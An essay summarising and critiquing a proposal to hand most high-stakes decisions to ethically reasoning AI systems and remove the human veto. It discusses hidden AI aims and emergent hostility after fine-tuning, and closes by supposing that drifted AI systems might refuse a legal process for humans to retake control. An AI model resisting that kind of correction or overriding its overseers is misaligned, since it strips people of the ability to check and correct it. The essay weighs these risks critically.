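Bentham's Bulldog proposes that people eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason about ethics and revise their values as they learn. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such systems could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to manage a world where technology changes very quickly. The transfer could be gradual. If digital minds gained political rights and came to far outnumber humans, they would eventually make most decisions without anyone overthrowing a government.

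The essay lists six conditions for the handover:

- strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims
- real skill in philosophy, and a willingness to hold moral views that people don't hold
- no wish to lock in the values they happen to have
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions they receive
- a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

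Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current AI systems' preferences aren't stable enough. GPT-4o suddenly became hostile after training on flawed computer code, which is a further reason for caution, because values that seem settled in tests may change with more training.

Much of the case depends on how bad a moral mistake would be. Totalism is the view that the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Under critical-level theories, adding a happy life makes things better only if its welfare is above some critical level. Suppose that level is 5 and a civilisation can use the same resources in two ways.

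| Use of resources | People | Welfare of each | Value under totalism | Value with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many barely happy lives | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | −40,000 |
| A few very happy lives | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

A totalist thinks the second population has only 1% of the value of the first. A critical-level theorist thinks the first is much worse than having no people at all. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the question still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that most voters would accept the correct answer if AI found it and it was strange.

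If there are no moral truths to find, the AI systems would look for a compromise. They might imitate a parliament whose seats matched the views people would hold after ideal reflection, with perhaps half going to totalists and a fifth to critical-level theorists. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a future based on the moral truth, if there is one, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses explain why the essay holds that ordinary human control would lose so much value.

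Anthropic's guidance to Claude on ethics already includes a version of this aim. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the company hopes Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it hopes Claude will follow ideals such as honesty and care, as people committed to them would refine them.

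Someone who cares about forests, rather than about whatever turns out to be good, may not want AI to follow the moral truth. If a reflective AI concluded that forests don't matter, she would not want to take its advice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a true moral claim describes something she should care about, so she ought to change her aims. That reply may satisfy moral realists, but it gives her little reason to accept the handover if she doesn't believe in such moral truths. The compromise would presumably give forests some weight, although perhaps much less than she does.

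It is harder to tell whether the conditions have been met. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, setting philosophy tests and, once people are confident in an AI's ability, asking it whether moral truths exist. But the handover is supposed to help most where an AI disagrees with nearly all philosophers, and in those cases people may again be unable to tell a moral discovery from a fault in its training. Bentham's Bulldog compares human oversight to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but moral questions lack the agreed standard of success that chess has.

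Requiring several companies' AI systems to agree on a plan would help if their mistakes were independent. If each of three systems had a 10% chance of approving a terrible plan, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. But systems trained on similar text by similar methods might make the same mistake, and the chance that all three approve the plan could then be close to 10%.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to AI to include a legal process for humans to take back control. The process would work only if the AI systems obeyed it. Faithful systems might, but systems that had drifted, or had concluded that human control would be a moral disaster, would have a reason to refuse. If humans kept enough independent power to force them to comply, humans would still hold the veto that the proposal is meant to remove.
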